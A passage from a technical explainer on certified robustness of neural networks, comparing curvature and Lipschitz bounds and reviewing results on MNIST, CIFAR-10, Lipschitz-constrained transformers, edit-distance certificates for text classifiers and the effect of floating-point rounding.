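If M(R) is the same for every R, this gives the same radius as the formula above.

### When a Lipschitz bound gives a larger radius

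Let K be a Lipschitz bound on the lead, so that the Lipschitz radius is m/K. Entesari and colleagues give the condition under which the curvature radius is at least as large. For one rival, it simplifies to

M ≤ 2K(K − G)/m

With K = 4, G = 0.5 and m = 1, the curvature radius is larger for any M below 28. If G = 4, this limit falls to zero, so a curvature bound cannot help. If G is 0.5 but the lead m is 10, M has to be below 2.8, because a larger lead extends the guarantee further from x, where the squared term dominates. Curvature bounds therefore help most at inputs where G is much smaller than K and the lead is modest.

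Combining the two bounds can give a larger radius than either gives alone. Suppose K = 4, G = 0.5, m = 1 and M = 28, so that each bound alone gives a radius of 0.25. The slope can rise from 0.5 to 4 only over a distance of at least 0.125, and the lead falls by at most 0.28 over that distance. Since the slope cannot exceed 4, the remaining lead of 0.72 lasts for at least another 0.18. The combined radius is about 0.30.

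### Proving that an adversarial example exists

The curvature bound can also prove that a prediction is fragile. If the input moves in the direction that lowers the lead fastest, the lead after a distance r is at most m − G·r + (M/2)·r². When G² is at least 2Mm, this reaches zero at

r = (G − √(G² − 2Mm))/M

so there must be a change of class within that distance. With m = 1, G = 4 and M = 2, r is 0.27. The curvature radius for the same numbers is 0.24, so the true distance to the nearest change of class for this rival lies between 0.24 and 0.27.

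Entesari and colleagues tested this on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network they had trained to have low curvature. It classified 56.19% of the test images correctly, and 47.16% had a certified radius of at least 36/255. They used the formula to prove that another 6.45% had an adversarial example within that distance. The true robust accuracy was therefore between 47.16% and 49.74%.

A standard attack lowered the upper limit further, to 48.46%. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, so the formula didn't narrow the range more than the attack did. The formula has the advantage of not needing a search, but it works for few inputs when the slope is small. On a 1-Lipschitz network, it proved only about 150 of roughly 5,000 correctly classified images to be fragile.

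### Why ReLU networks have no curvature bound

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network can change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small distance. No finite M allows for this. Measuring the Hessian would not reveal the problem, because a ReLU network is linear inside each region and its Hessian is zero at almost every input. For example, the spike in the first section has zero curvature almost everywhere.

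A curvature bound requires an activation whose slope changes gradually. Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of the ReLU. Its slope stays between 0 and 1, and its second derivative never exceeds 0.25. Tanh, an S-shaped activation, has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most 0.77 in absolute value.

Smoothness alone doesn't make M small. The function log(1 + exp(βz))/β is also smooth and approaches the ReLU as β grows. Raising β from 1 to 100 reduces its maximum error in approximating the ReLU from 0.69 to 0.007, but increases its maximum second derivative from 0.25 to 25.

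Smooth activations also conflict with a design choice in the strongest 1-Lipschitz networks. LipNeXt uses absolute values, which never shrink a small change because their slope is either −1 or 1. That slope jumps at zero, so LipNeXt has no finite M. A smooth activation would have to pass through a slope of 0 to get from −1 to 1, and there it would remove small changes completely.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, partly get around the problem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They bound each ReLU above and below with quadratic functions over the range of inputs it can receive, then combine these into a quadratic lower limit on the lead. On MNIST, their average certified radius was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for CROWN, an established method that mostly uses linear limits. Their method took 2.3 seconds per image, while CROWN took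 0.14 seconds.

### Bounding the curvature of a whole network

For networks with smooth activations, Singla and Feizi derive an exact formula for the Hessian of a score:

H(x) = sum over hidden layers k of Bₖᵀ·Dₖ·Bₖ

Bₖ is the Jacobian, with respect to x, of the values entering layer k's activations. Dₖ is a diagonal matrix. Its diagonal entry for each neuron in the layer is the activation's second derivative at that neuron multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron's output. Each term is the curvature contributed by one layer.

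Bₖ appears twice, so the curvature bound grows with the square of the size of the weights before an activation. For example, 3·tanh(2x) has a slope of at most 6 and a curvature of at most 3 × 0.77 × 2², or about 9.2. Doubling the inner weight from 2 to 4 doubles the largest slope but quadruples the largest curvature.

Singla and Feizi turn the formula into a bound by replacing every quantity that depends on x with an upper limit. They bound ‖Bₖ‖ by the product of the spectral norms of the layers up to k and the largest slopes of the activations between them. They bound the other slopes using the absolute values of the later weights. For networks with one hidden layer, they get a tighter bound by choosing the worst second derivative for each neuron separately.

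Entesari and colleagues instead move through the network one layer at a time. If g is the part of the network so far and f is the next layer, the chain rule for second derivatives gives

M of the combination ≤ M_f·L_g² + L_f·M_g

The first term bounds the effect of changes in f's slope. Moving x by one unit moves f's input by up to L_g, and g's slope multiplies the resulting change in f's slope by up to L_g again. The second term bounds the effect of changes in g's slope, which f can magnify by up to L_f.

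Depth can make the curvature bound very large. If ten layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature bound of 1, the Lipschitz product is 1,024, but the curvature bound for the whole network is 523,776. If each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead, the layers' curvature bounds add up to 10. A 1-Lipschitz network with smooth activations is therefore a good starting point for a curvature bound.

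The layer-by-layer rule applies to convolutions, residual layers and networks with several outputs. It also covers activations such as the exponential linear unit, whose slope changes gradually even though its second derivative is undefined at zero. On a six-layer MNIST network, the rule gave larger certified radii than Singla and Feizi's bound in the same certification procedure.

Entesari and colleagues tighten the bounds further by fixing one of the two points in the definition of the Lipschitz constant at x. A certificate only compares x with other inputs, so the bound doesn't have to hold between every pair. For tanh at x = 2, the largest average slope from that point to any other is below 0.582, while the global Lipschitz constant is 1. In tests on MNIST networks of several depths, these "anchored" constants significantly lowered both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds.

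Both methods need an upper limit on each layer's spectral norm, which is slow to compute exactly for convolutions. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, rearrange the kernel into a matrix in four ways and prove that the convolution's norm is at most

√(kernel height × kernel width) × the smallest of the four matrices' norms

This assumes circular padding and a kernel that moves one pixel at a time. For the earlier kernel (1/√2, 1/√2), all four matrices have norm 1, so the formula gives √2, which is exact.

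On 17 convolutions from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the bound was 1.8 times the true norm for the first layer and 1.02 to 1.55 times for the others. Computing it took about 0.03 seconds per layer, while one exact method usually took several seconds. But the errors multiply across layers, and the product of the 17 ratios is about 60. A curvature bound for a smooth network with the same layers would contain the square of the product of norms, so these errors alone could make it about 3,600 times too large.

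### Penalising the bound during training

Ordinary training leaves the proven M far too large, so Singla and Feizi add γ·M to the loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows MNIST networks with 1,024 sigmoid neurons in each hidden layer, all trained on adversarial examples. To get the measured curvature, they take the largest value among the test images for each pair of classes, then average over the pairs.

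| Layers | Penalty γ | Clean accuracy | Measured curvature | Proven bound M | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.8% | 7.2 | 72 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 98.6% | 2.8 | 5.5 | 95.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 98.5% | 19.2 | 3,295 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 98.2% | 2.0 | 8.7 | 95.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 98.2% | 87.0 | 343,582 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 97.8% | 1.7 | 10.2 | 93.4% |

Without the penalty, the bound for the four-layer network is about 3,900 times the measured curvature. Even with a lead of 10 and a gradient of zero, such a bound would give a certified radius of only 0.008. With the penalty, the bound is about six times the measured value, and clean accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. The penalty also lowers the curvature, but most of the improvement comes from bringing the bound closer to the measured value.

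### Finding the nearest adversarial example exactly

Singla and Feizi's certificate uses M differently from the closed formula. The aim is to find the point x′ closest to x at which the lead is zero. This is hard in general because the lead may rise and fall many times. They instead minimise

½·‖x′ − x‖² + η·lead(x′)

for a chosen number η. The distance term has a curvature of 1 in every direction, and the lead's curvature is never more than M in size. If η is at most 1/M in size, the sum cannot curve downwards anywhere, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a false minimum.

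The minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary, because the second term is zero on the boundary. The method searches for the η that gives the largest lower bound. If the corresponding x′ lies exactly on the boundary, it is the nearest point where the rival class's score equals the predicted class's, and the certificate cannot be improved.

With penalties between 0.03 and 0.07, this happened for 44% of the MNIST test images with a two-layer network, 23% with three layers and 20% with four. Without the penalty, the shares were 2.2%, 0.12% and 0.01%. The search uses up to 600 gradient computations per image, while the closed formula needs the gradient only at x. Because the search stops after a limited number of steps, a strict certificate has to allow for any remaining error in the minimum.

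A similar calculation can find the worst input for adversarial training, which an ordinary search may miss. Singla and Feizi look for the input within a distance of 0.5 that makes the lead smallest. For the same penalised networks, they could prove they had found this input for every test image. Without the penalty, they could prove this for 5% of images with the two-layer network and none with the deeper ones. They then train on these inputs while penalising M.

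### Certified accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The next table compares this training method with the better of two bound-propagation methods, COAP and CROWN-IBP. The radius is 1.58, enough to turn two pixels from black to white. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The curvature networks use softplus, and the others use ReLUs.

| Images | Layers | Curvature: clean | Curvature: certified | Bound propagation: clean | Bound propagation: certified |
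|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 98.7% | 69.8% | 89.5% | 45.0% |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.4% | 57.8% | 87.8% | 44.7% |
| MNIST | 4 | 95.6% | 53.2% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 80.3% | 54.4% | 70.7% | 48.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 78.4% | 53.4% | 70.8% | 48.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 75.6% | 49.6% | 70.2% | 48.1% |

The curvature method has higher clean and certified accuracy in every row, but its advantage shrinks as the networks get deeper. On MNIST, the lead in certified accuracy falls from about 25 percentage points to 9.

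The certified figures may also be somewhat too high, because Singla and Feizi normally check only the class with the second-highest score. A full certificate requires the smallest radius over all nine other classes. The second-highest class usually has the smallest radius, though. For one two-layer network, the average radius was 1.55 against that class and 2.00 against a randomly chosen class.

Training matters as much as the choice of certificate. For a four-layer sigmoid network with ordinary training, the curvature certificate gave an average certified radius of 0.0045, compared with 0.195 from CROWN. After training with the curvature penalty and adversarial examples, the radii were 1.06 and 0.40 respectively. Penalising curvature favours the curvature certificate, so this comparison doesn't show that curvature bounds are better for networks in general.

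Randomised smoothing gave similar results at a radius of 0.5. With sigmoid networks, the curvature method certified 95.6%, 95.0% and 93.4% of the test images for two, three and four layers. The best results for smoothing, which the researchers adapted to consider only one rival class, were 93.8%, 94.0% and 93.7%. Singla and Feizi prove that smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ itself limits the curvature of a class's share of the votes to at most 1/σ².

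### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on CIFAR-10. In Singla and Feizi's experiments, the curvature penalty raised the certified accuracy of a four-layer network at radius 0.5 from 0% to 21%, but its clean accuracy was only 48%.

Entesari and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, using their layer-by-layer bound as the penalty. In the table, CRM is a 2023 method that trains for a large Lipschitz-based radius, and SLL is the 1-Lipschitz residual layer described earlier.

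| Network | Training | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | CRM | 0.7 million | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Same | Curvature penalty | 0.7 million | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| 6 fully connected layers | CRM | 4 million | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Same | Curvature penalty | 4 million | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
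| 1-Lipschitz, 4 layers | SLL | 1 million | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Same | SLL with curvature penalty | 1 million | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

For the networks without a built-in Lipschitz constraint, the curvature method improved both clean and certified accuracy. Adding it to the 1-Lipschitz network raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 5.1 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4 points.

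The results in the table differ in both training and certificate, so they don't show how much each contributes. In a separate test on a fully connected network trained with the curvature penalty, the curvature radius was larger than the Lipschitz radius for every test image.

All these results are well below the best ones for Lipschitz bounds. At radius 36/255, the highest figure in the table is 52.1%, while a LipNeXt model with 64 million parameters reaches 71.2%. The largest network in the table has 4 million parameters, and LipNeXt also has a different architecture, so the gap doesn't show which kind of bound would be better at equal size.

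### Penalising curvature only at the training points

A penalty on the proven M limits curvature everywhere, whereas several other methods penalise an estimate of the curvature at the training inputs. Two of these, both from 2019, are curvature regularisation (CURE) by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and local linearity regularisation by Qin and colleagues. Neither provides a certificate, but according to Singla and Feizi, both made networks about as robust under attack as adversarial training did.

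Mustafa and colleagues based a penalty of this kind on their radius formula. For each training input and each rival class, they add the norm of the lead's gradient and a multiple of the spectral norm of the lead's Hessian to the loss. The Hessian of one MNIST score has 784 × 784 entries, about 615,000, so computing it for every input and rival would take too long.

They avoid this by computing only products of the Hessian with a vector. Each product shows how the gradient changes when the input moves in the vector's direction, and takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Ten steps of gradient ascent on the direction find a vector that the Hessian stretches strongly. The length of the stretched vector estimates the norm, and training adjusts the weights to lower this estimate.

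The theorem requires the largest curvature anywhere within distance R of the input. The penalty uses the curvature at the input itself instead, assuming the two are similar. This assumption can fail badly. The curvature of the earlier ripple sin(1000x)/1000 is zero at x = 0 but reaches its maximum of 1,000 only 0.0016 away.

Mustafa and colleagues therefore measured robustness with attacks. They ran two versions of a standard attack with 50 steps and 10 random starts, and used the lower of the two accuracies. On MNIST, their Hessian penalty, a penalty on the gradient alone and adversarial training were all quite effective against changes of size up to 4.0. Against larger changes, the Hessian penalty did better than the gradient penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, it again did better than the gradient penalty, but worse than adversarial training for changes up to 4.0. Mustafa and colleagues call these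 results preliminary.

Srinivas and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture instead. According to Entesari and colleagues, the new architecture capped curvature by using a variant of softplus and bounding the Lipschitz constants of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. Srinivas and colleagues also reported better robustness in experiments rather than certified accuracy.

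Singla and Feizi's tests show how much measured and proven robustness can differ. The table gives results for a three-layer sigmoid network on MNIST at radius 0.5. PGD and TRADES are forms of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.8% | 96.1% | 0% |
| TRADES | 99.0% | 96.8% | 0% |
| Curvature penalty and adversarial examples | 98.2% | 95.7% | 95.0% |

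The first two networks may be as robust as the attacks suggest. The 0% reflects the looseness of their proven curvature bounds, which are so large that the average certified radius is below 0.1. For the third network, true robust accuracy against the runner-up class is between 95.0% and 95.7%, and clean accuracy drops by less than one point.

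## Extending the bounds to transformers and language models

The certified networks described so far are mostly image classifiers made of matrices, convolutions and simple activations. Language models are transformers, which also contain attention layers. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the size of its inputs is limited, which makes a useful bound much harder to obtain.

### How attention works

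A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a vector called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through alternating attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and small feed-forward networks (MLPs), which process each position separately. Finally, the model predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score.

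An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. It then computes its output at position i in three steps:

1. Take the dot product of query i with every key and divide by √d, where d is the length of the query vector.
2. Apply softmax to these scores, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the values using these weights.

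In self-attention, the input determines both the values and the weights used to average them, whereas the weights in an ordinary layer are fixed after training.

A small example shows the effect on the slope. Suppose every token is a single number, the three matrices all equal 1, and the text has three tokens, t, a and −a. The output at the first position is

f(t) = (t·exp(t²) + a·exp(ta) − a·exp(−ta)) / (exp(t²) + exp(ta) + exp(−ta))

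At t = 0 all the scores are zero, so the output is the plain average, which is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2a²)/3, which is 1 when a = 1, 67 when a = 10 and 6,667 when a = 100. With a = 100, moving t from 0 to 0.01 makes the weight on 100 about seven times the weight on −100 and raises the output from 0 to 57.5. Since a can be as large as we like, no single L works for all inputs.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded, because the layer multiplies its input by itself. Softmax alone does have a Lipschitz constant, which is 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) reports measured slopes of 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2 and 0.4995 on scores from Qwen3, so this constant cannot be meaningfully lowered.

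Kim and his co-authors propose L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with minus the squared distance between query and key. With it, the slope at t = 0 in the example is 1.4 for a = 1 and almost exactly 1 for a = 10, because tokens far from t get almost no weight. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, but Brau and colleagues note that the bound gets worse as the text gets longer.

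### The bound for inputs of limited size

If every token's vector has length at most r, standard attention does have a finite bound. Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived one for a layer with a single set of queries, keys and values. In the form given by Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, it is

L ≤ √3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖²·r⁴·(4n + 1) + n)

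Here n is the number of tokens and A is W_KᵀW_Q/√d. The table gives the bound when ‖W_V‖ and ‖A‖ are both 1.

| Largest token length (r) | Tokens (n) | Bound for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 122 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 99,000 |

For large r, the bound grows in proportion to r² and √n. The last row is the most realistic, because Meyer and colleagues report that the largest vectors in BERT-base, an early language model, have a size of roughly 30.

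The factor √n arises because all n positions can put their whole weight on the same token. Moving that token then moves each of the n outputs by the same distance, so together the outputs move √n times as far as the token in the Euclidean norm.

This growth is real, not an artifact of the proof, for n up to 1 + exp(2r²γ), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. If A is the identity matrix, γ is 1/8, and with r = 10 the limit is about 72 billion tokens.

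For even longer texts, there is a bound that doesn't depend on n at all:

L ≤ ‖W_V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖r²) · exp(2‖A‖r²)

With both norms equal to 1 and r = 1, this bound is about 30, which is tighter than the earlier bound for texts of about 60 tokens or more. With r = 10, it is about 10⁸⁹.

### Normalisation and residual connections

Most transformers already keep the inputs to attention within a ball by using layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. A normalised token with 768 entries has a length of at most √768, or about 28, before any learned rescaling.

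But the normalisation step can itself be very steep. Take a token with the two entries (a, −a). Normalisation turns it into (1, −1) for any positive a, however small, and into (−1, 1) for any negative a. It therefore magnifies a change in a from 0.001 to −0.001 by a factor of 1,000. Brau and colleagues point out that this factor grows without limit as the variation among the entries approaches zero.

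In practice, programmers add a small number ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The first entry of the output is then a/√(a² + ε), whose slope is at most 1/√ε. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) can therefore count layer normalisation among the Lipschitz parts of a transformer. But with ε = 10⁻⁶ the slope can reach 1,000, so a product bound would include that factor for every normalisation layer.

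Residual connections also make the bound grow, because each one multiplies it by 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of its block. Even if that constant is only 1, the bound doubles at each layer, and 24 layers multiply it by about 17 million.

LipsFormer, a 2023 transformer design, replaces the standard attention, normalization and residual connections. It compares queries and keys by the angle between them, subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, and gives the residual branches small weights. But it does not constrain the weight matrices during training, so its Lipschitz bound is not known until training ends.

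### Keeping the weights small throughout training

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) constrains the weights at every training step. It measures a vector by its RMS size, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. It measures a change to a text by the largest RMS change in any one token, which avoids the factor √n. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can increase the RMS size of a vector.

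The choice of optimiser mattered. AdamW, the usual one, places no useful limit on the norm of each update. Muon keeps the norm of each update to at most the learning rate η, so ordinary weight decay is enough to limit the norm of the weights. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, where λ sets its strength. If λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a weight matrix of norm 10 loses 0.01 of its norm to decay and gains at most 0.01 from the update, so its norm cannot rise above 10.

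Decay shrinks all of a matrix's singular values, though only the largest ones need shrinking. Newhouse and colleagues therefore designed a "spectral soft cap", which applies two polynomials to every singular value s:

first s − αs³, then s + αs³

An engineer can do this by multiplying the weight matrix with itself and its transpose, without computing the singular values. Suppose the cap is 1, an update can add at most 0.02, and α = 0.1. A singular value that has risen to 1.02 falls back to 0.99, while one of 0.1 changes by less than a millionth. The researchers prove that, for a given learning rate, some α always keeps the norm below the cap.

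They compared methods across 2,400 training runs of small CIFAR-10 classifiers and 2-million-parameter transformers trained on Shakespeare. Muon consistently gave a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. In one pair of CIFAR-10 networks with about 45% accuracy, the bound was 15.2 with Muon and the soft cap, compared with 7,619 with AdamW and weight decay. The Muon network also kept more of its accuracy under attack.

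### Adding up the bound

Newhouse and colleagues also changed the architecture, mostly following earlier work by Large and colleagues. They removed layer normalisation and rescaled the activation function so that its slope never exceeds 1. A residual layer computes a weighted average of its input and its block's output, with weights 23/24 and 1/24 in a network with 24 such layers. If the bound before a layer is L and the block's own bound is B, the bound after it is

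(23/24)·L + (1/24)·L·B

When B is 1, the bound doesn't grow, however deep the network is.

Attention needs two more changes. The usual division by √d assumes that queries and keys point in unrelated directions. If d = 128 and a query and a key of RMS size 1 point in the same direction, their dot product is 128. Dividing by √128 leaves a score of 11.3, while dividing by 128 leaves 1. With this second scaling, the step from queries, keys and values to the output has a bound of

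max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest RMS sizes of the queries, keys and values. The researchers also divide the output by 3, because a change in the input alters all three.

This bound is 1 only if the queries, keys and values stay small, so the calculation starts by finding the maximum possible size of the activations at each layer. When every matrix has a cap of 1, the activations never exceed 1.

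With a cap of 16 instead, the two matrices in an MLP can together magnify a change by a factor of 256, so a residual layer with an MLP can multiply the bound by 23/24 + 256/24, or about 11.6. Twelve such layers contribute a factor of about 10¹³. The attention layers contribute far more, because their bound contains the product of two activation sizes, and the limits on those sizes also grow from layer to layer.

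### Accuracy at different bounds

One of the smallest models, a transformer with three pairs of attention and MLP layers and a bound below 2, predicted the next character of Shakespeare correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a standard baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. The baseline comes from a public contest to train a model with roughly GPT-2's design as quickly as possible. Accuracy here is how often the model gives the correct next token the highest score.

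| Model | Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

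The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than its 21.2% accuracy may suggest. Its loss of 5.05 is equivalent to guessing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model with a cap of 16 matched the baseline but needed four times as much training text. Without a cap, the modified architecture failed to train.

The bound of 10 is also slightly too low. Newhouse and colleagues' fast version of spectral normalisation lets matrix norms exceed the cap by about 10%, so a strict certificate would need the measured norms. Their formula for an MLP also divides by 1.1289 to account for the rescaled activation, which is a mistake because the rescaling only brings the activation's slope down to 1. Correcting this would raise the bound of 10 by about 6% and would make no practical difference to a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

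### What these bounds guarantee

With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the output is guaranteed to change by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so two different inputs stored in that format cannot be this close, and the guarantee covers only the input already tested.

Even a bound of 10 guarantees little about the predicted token. The output is a list of about 50,000 scores, and its RMS size averages over all of them, so an RMS change of 1 could consist of the top score falling by 158 and the runner-up rising by 158, with no change in the rest. If the top score leads by 10, the bound guarantees the same prediction only if every token's embedding moves by less than about 0.003 in RMS size. Two embeddings of RMS size 1 that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart, so this guarantee would not cover replacing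 one word with another.

Newhouse and colleagues argue that the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound operates far from the worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, far below what the layer-by-layer calculation allows. The baseline's largest was 148,480, though the comparison is a little unfair because the baseline squares its ReLU outputs and the constrained model doesn't.

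The small activations make it plausible that the true Lipschitz constant is far below 10²⁶⁴, but they don't prove it, because other inputs might produce larger activations. A proven limit on the activations would not limit the slope either. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. Newhouse and colleagues leave tighter methods, such as those of Fazlyab's group, to future work. They suggest that progress may require a different architecture or something other than a global Lipschitz bound.

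### Larger models

Developers of larger models have used related techniques to make training more stable or effective. Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon that limits the query and key weights to stop attention scores from growing too large. It doesn't limit the other weight matrices, so it doesn't bound the whole network. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 14 billion parameters and proposed a "Lipschitz-Optimizer", but its purpose is to help models learn artificially scrambled languages.

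Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

### A transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in one token

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, take a different approach. They separate the input into a query token x and a context, which is the collection of tokens that x attends to. Their attention layer computes

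x − η · (weighted average of Ay over the context tokens y)

where the weight on y is proportional to exp(x·Ay). The same matrix A determines both the weights and the values.

This makes the layer a step of gradient descent, because the weighted average is the gradient, with respect to x, of the logarithm of the average of exp(x·Ay). That function is convex, and its curvature is at most the largest value of ‖Ay‖² in the context. The attention layer is 1-Lipschitz in x if η is at most 2 divided by that maximum, by the same argument as for the convex potential layer.

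In the earlier example with A = 1 and a context of a and −a, standard attention has a slope of a² for a query near 0, which is 10,000 when a = 100. The new layer with the largest allowed η computes x − (2/a)·tanh(ax), whose slope always lies between −1 and 1.

A full transformer alternates these layers with MLP layers of the convex potential type. For a fixed context of any length, the transformer is 1-Lipschitz in the query. The allowed η depends on how large the tokens can be, so an engineer has to track their range from layer to layer.

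The approximation theorem states that, over any closed and bounded set of tokens, these transformers can come arbitrarily close to every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C. Like Murari and colleagues' first theorem about residual networks, it covers only networks whose overall Lipschitz constants happen to be small enough, so an engineer would still need a way to keep them that small during training.

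Most of a language model's input is context, and the architecture guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant with respect to that context is finite, so a small change to the prompt could still have a large effect. The constant's value depends on the number of layers and the range of the tokens.

### Distance between texts

Two images separated by a small Euclidean distance normally look alike, but text has no equally natural distance. Meyer and colleagues note that the set of possible inputs is finite. Every token comes from a fixed list, so most points near an embedding don't correspond to any text. A certificate for a ball around an embedding covers other texts only if the ball contains another token's embedding.

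Two tokens with similar embeddings may also have different meanings. Embeddings reflect how people use words, and opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar sentences. If their embeddings are close, a model with a small Lipschitz constant has to give similar answers to questions that differ only in which of the two words they use.

Word order also affects meaning, as in Jia and colleagues' sentences "The earth revolves around the sun" and "The sun revolves around the earth", which contain the same words but make opposite claims. Furuya and colleagues measure the distance between two contexts by how far, on average, the tokens of one would have to move to match the tokens of the other. By this measure, the distance between the two sentences is zero unless the embeddings also record each word's position.

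Adding a single word to a question, such as "not", can also reverse the correct answer. The true function is then steep at that point, and a model too smooth to follow it will be wrong. For images, engineers can choose a radius small enough that the correct label almost never changes, but in text even the smallest possible edit can change the correct answer.

### Certifying text classifiers against edits

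The Levenshtein distance is a suitable distance for text. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, so "cat" and "cart" are at distance 1. Deleting the first character of a document also counts as one edit, whereas a position-by-position comparison would find changes almost everywhere because every later character moves by one position.

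*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, the first method for computing the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional text classifier with respect to Levenshtein distance. If the classifier's kernel is five characters wide, each character appears in up to five windows, so one edit can affect several of the convolution's outputs.

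The layers inside the network produce sequences of vectors instead of characters. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the ERP distance, a version of edit distance for such sequences. Replacing a vector increases the distance by an amount that depends on how different the new vector is, and inserting or deleting a vector increases it by an amount that depends on the vector's size. LipsLev divides each layer's output by the layer's Lipschitz constant, so that the whole classifier has a constant of at most 1. A single run of the network then gives the margin, which determines the certified number of edits.

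Checking every edited text separately becomes impractical as the number of allowed edits grows. A 200-character text with a 60-character alphabet has about 24,000 possible single edits and roughly 290 million pairs of edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that LipsLev is four orders of magnitude faster than existing verification methods.

On AG-News, a collection of news stories that a classifier sorts into four topics, the certified robust accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. A classifier that always predicted the same topic would get 25% under any number of edits, so the certificate for two edits is valid but too weak to be useful.

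Topic classification is also an easy case for this kind of guarantee, because changing one character rarely changes what a news story is about. For a question about opening hours, the single edit from "the shop is now open" to "the shop is not open" changes the correct answer. A paraphrase with the same meaning may be dozens of edits away, far outside any radius that LipsLev certified.

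## Checking that a claimed certificate holds

A claimed radius can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. The certificates described so far rest on theorems about real numbers, but computers store most numbers only approximately, and the program that computes a certificate can also contain mistakes.

### What rounding does to a Lipschitz constant

Neural networks usually run in float32, a format that stores each number to 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. After every addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number in the format. Each rounding normally introduces a relative error of at most one part in 17 million, but even errors this small can make the network violate a Lipschitz bound.

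Consider f(x) = 1 + x, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The next float32 number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. If x = 2⁻²⁴, the exact sum is halfway between the two, and the processor rounds it down to 1. If x rises by 2⁻⁴⁷, the smallest step the format allows there, the computed result rises to 1 + 2⁻²³. The result has changed by 2²⁴ times as much as x, or about 17 million times.

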